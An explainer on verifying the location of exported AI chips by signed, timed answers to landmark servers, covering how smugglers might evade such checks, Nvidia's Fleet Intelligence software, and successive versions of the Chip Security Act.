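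3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip maker's records, which shows which chip answered.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signals could have covered in that time.

The random number matters because an owner could otherwise record an answer, move the chip and replay the recording from the approved site.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds, the signals covered at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km. The island of Hainan, in China's far south, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fiber. The chip couldn't be in Hainan even if its owner had a faster connection, because at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, a 4-millisecond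 answer still puts it within 600 km.

Kuala Lumpur is also within 400 km of Singapore, so this answer doesn't show which country the chip is in. If the chip also answered a second server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it would have to be within 100 km of that city, and therefore outside Singapore.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. An answer that takes 25 milliseconds to reach Singapore could come from Hainan, or from Jakarta over a busy network. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that the method is hard to cheat because an attacker can add delay but can't remove it, and added delay only widens the area where the chip might be. Landmark servers are therefore most useful close to where the chips are supposed to be. A server in Hong Kong could never show that a chip is far away, because a slow answer might come from Malaysia or from a chip across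 the street whose owner had delayed it.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) are less confident in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warning that an owner with private fiber and very fast connections could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. Both views can be right, because there are two ways to use the timings. One uses the speed of light to calculate the farthest the chip could be from a server, a limit that no connection can get around, however fast. The other combines the delays to several servers into a best estimate of the chip's position, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. If that estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds, an unusually fast line could make it wrong. The maximum distance is less precise but safer for enforcement.

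### What the answer depends on

A signed answer is only as trustworthy as the key, the chip's firmware and the landmark server.

If someone extracts the key from a chip, a decoy in Malaysia can answer location checks while the real chip is used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia didn't design the feature that protects these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Extraction would probably take laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler with as many chips as INF Tech rented would have to extract 2,304 keys.

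A flaw in the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, could be worse because one attack might work on every chip of the same model. The maker can fix the flaw with an update, but an owner who wants to exploit it may try to reinstall the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against such reinstallation is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

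The landmark server is a target too. Avellar and Grunewald note that an attacker who controls one can falsify its timings directly.

Tee and Happel tested a way to identify chips without a stored key. Their program makes parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences make the order of the updates vary from chip to chip, so the order serves as a fingerprint. They rented 24 H200s through Vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised that to 100%.

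The method is not ready for use in location checks. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips heat up, age or travel, or that fingerprints can be used to tell thousands of chips apart.

Other evidence of location is weaker, though some of it is easier to collect:

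| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and timed answer | The chip is within a certain distance of the server | A stolen key, flawed firmware or a compromised server |
| Network address | Where the connection joins the internet | The owner can route traffic through another country |
| Telemetry, such as temperature and power use | The chip is running, and how hard | The owner may control the software that reports it |
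| GPS | The position of a receiver | Signals don't reach the inside of data centers, and attackers can fake them |
| Serial number on a label | Which chip the label belongs to | Someone can put the label on another machine |

An alleged smuggling scheme shows the weakness of labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to replace servers that had already gone to China. A replica can't sign a random number with the missing chip's key, so inspectors who asked for that signature would have had a much better chance of noticing the swap.

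### The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software

By July 2025, a small team of data-center security specialists had demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100. They built the prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software, according to *The Chip Security Act* (2025), in which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues for the bill of that name. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the team's landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service.

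The demonstration showed that a chip could answer such a check without new hardware. Neither account gives the measured error or describes an attempt to cheat the check, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a smuggler.

Claims about accuracy vary widely. Tang and Tran described early prototypes that locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, while the Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles for the method in general. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of 60 miles is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but would be less reassuring for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 100 miles from the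 Chinese border. Even an error of 20 miles is too large to distinguish neighboring data centers.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced its own location software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It locates chips using telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that Nvidia officially offered it to large cloud companies for managing their machines. Customers could choose whether to use it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch for disabling chips remotely.

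Signed answers through Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The earlier prototype ran on an H100, so the limit seems to be at least partly Nvidia's choice.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-U.S. "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, possibly fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia hasn't given a start date or said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses.

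### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led a similar one in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

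Later versions lengthened the deadlines and made some duties optional. The table takes the June text from Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and the two earlier versions from a blog post that compares them, Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | After 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
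| Companies must tell BIS when a check fails | Yes | Yes | Only if Commerce decides so |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | After one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Commerce must then require suitable ones | Yes | No, but it may | No, but it may |

Under the June text, a "chip security mechanism" can be a timed answer from the chip, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from an American-headquartered company that has kept continuous control of the chips. Commerce can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The bill could therefore become law without most exported chips ever sending a location signal.

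The June text does not apply to chips inside the United States or require hardware changes for location checks. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage to foreign chipmakers and other conditions were met.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the defense package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for stronger chip restrictions on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one negotiators needed to attach the act and two other bills. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, according to Faisal. Congress had not yet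 released the final text, which may differ from the June version.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters argue mainly that BIS can't inspect enough sites to catch smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It also argues that reliable tracking would let the United States sell more chips to countries it considers risky. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that location checks could also help ordinary cloud users confirm that their data stays where local law requires.

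The cost of the checks themselves looks small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Indosat paid about $12.5 million for four of its 32 racks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

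In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check doesn't need a kill switch or a backdoor. The Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids them, but the June text says only that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

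The dispute over feasibility has narrowed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement them. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but the basic version is now hard to call infeasible because Nvidia plans to require its own. "Untested" is still fair if it means that nobody has shown how the method performs at scale against owners determined to defeat it.

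Trade associations also pointed out that many data centers are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Such a site couldn't answer a landmark server, so it would need on-site audits or another mechanism the bill allows.

The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defense package, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A data center's address is rarely secret, so buyers probably worry more about what else the software might send. Nvidia could address much of that worry by letting them inspect the code.

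### Renting a chip out and selling it

Intermediaries who only rent, resell or sublease computing time barely affect a location check, because their contracts don't change a chip's key or its distance from a landmark server. A check on the chips in Datasection's additional order would have given the same result if their owner had rented them directly to the customer.

A small exception is rentals that give the tenant the whole machine, including its operating system. If the location software runs on that operating system, the tenant may be able to switch it off, so the owner would have to forbid that in the lease. With a sublease, each company would have to pass the condition on to the next.

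Selling the hardware makes much more difference. Chips often go from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally a data center. The signed answer still identifies the chip after each sale, but it doesn't identify the new owner or show whether the sale was lawful. If nobody updates the record of where the chip belongs, even an accurate answer is hard to interpret, because a chip in Thailand could have been stolen or bought legally last month.

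Location checks also miss chips that are still in boxes, and more resellers can mean that chips pass through more warehouses and go longer without being checked. A smuggler can extend that period indefinitely by never connecting a chip to the landmark servers.

Small hosts would also create many more harmless gaps for regulators to deal with. A large data center keeps its chips running almost constantly, but someone who rents out one server on a marketplace may turn it off whenever it has no customer. The June text reduces this problem by excluding chips that companies don't design or market for AI data centers, which should leave out most hosts with gaming cards.

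Older chips are also hard to cover. A firmware update could add location checks to some chips that are already abroad, but their owners would have to install it. The bill's requirement applies when someone exports or reexports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. A lawful resale in Malaysia could therefore bring an older chip under the requirement. An owner who kept the chip, or sold it illegally, would have little reason to update it.

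### Who must act on a missing answer

A location check without a kill switch can't stop a chip from working. If a chip stops responding, it may have failed, lost its network connection or been moved to China, and someone has to find out which.

Following up on chips that stop reporting could be a lot of work. If 1% of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers failed to report on a given day, there would be 1,000 cases. The ten additional employees in the budget office's estimate would have 100 each, on top of writing rules and processing licenses. Some chips would stop reporting permanently for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-center GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, 450 of the 100,000 would disappear from the system each year without any smuggling.

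The chip maker is usually the first to notice that a chip is not where it should be, but after several sales it may not know who has it. The original exporter knows only its own buyer. Nvidia and the server builders must look into warning signs, but under current law they are not responsible for what later sellers do unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. US export law also binds foreign resellers, because the controls apply to the chip wherever it goes. BIS can fine them, but collecting the money or getting evidence from abroad may require another government's help.

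The June text would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and to make anyone involved in selling or distributing chips supply that information. Rehman argues that this record should be mandatory. The text would also require Commerce to ask the public which categories of people the reporting requirement should cover.

Rehman has a good point, at least about resale. A seller could remain responsible for a chip until the buyer had registered it and taken over the duty to answer location checks. That would give honest sellers a reason to check their buyers, and it would give BIS someone to contact when a chip stopped responding.

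Avellar and Grunewald suggest that if a chip does not respond to location checks, BIS could order its owner to send it to a nearby US embassy or another American office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that was secretly in China would be hard to return in time, and the test would work even on chips that had never been connected. But the owner could refuse, and BIS's main response would be to cut off its supply of new chips. Losing that supply would hurt a growing data center, but it would not matter to a shell company that its owners had already abandoned.

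### The right place and the wrong user

Even a perfect location record can't show who is using a chip. If a rental like INF Tech's in Jakarta now needs a license and has none, a location check won't reveal the violation.

The June version of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce to study mechanisms that can show whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. But the mechanisms Commerce would then have to mandate need only detect diversion, not unauthorized remote use.

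The proposals that could identify those users soonest rely on records. Avellar and Grunewald write that in about a year, BIS could introduce audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia already asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia can check the names, but a customer on the list may still be renting for someone else.

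More ambitious proposals would have the hardware provide evidence of what it is running. Many chips have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. This environment can sign a statement about the software it has loaded. In principle, a data center could use this to confirm that a cluster was running a recommender system, which BIS's rule exempts, and not training a chatbot. Somebody would first have to inspect and approve the recommender's code, and do so again whenever the tenant changed it.

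This technology is much less mature than location checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as open questions whether such environments can reliably attest to the data a chip is processing and how to keep them from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance. A signed record of every job could expose a company's unreleased products or a journalist's research, the kind of information customers buy confidential computing to protect. A system that revealed only whether a job belonged to a permitted category would be less intrusive, but someone would have to define the categories and prevent the operator from collecting more.

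Another idea, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is to add a secure processor that enforces rules on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could govern the chip remotely wherever it was. That version would also give regulators far more control than a location check does, so foreign buyers would probably object even more strongly.

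Neither kind of hardware could identify the tenant on its own. A chip can sign a statement that it is running work for account 4821, but someone still has to find out who opened that account and whose work is running in it.
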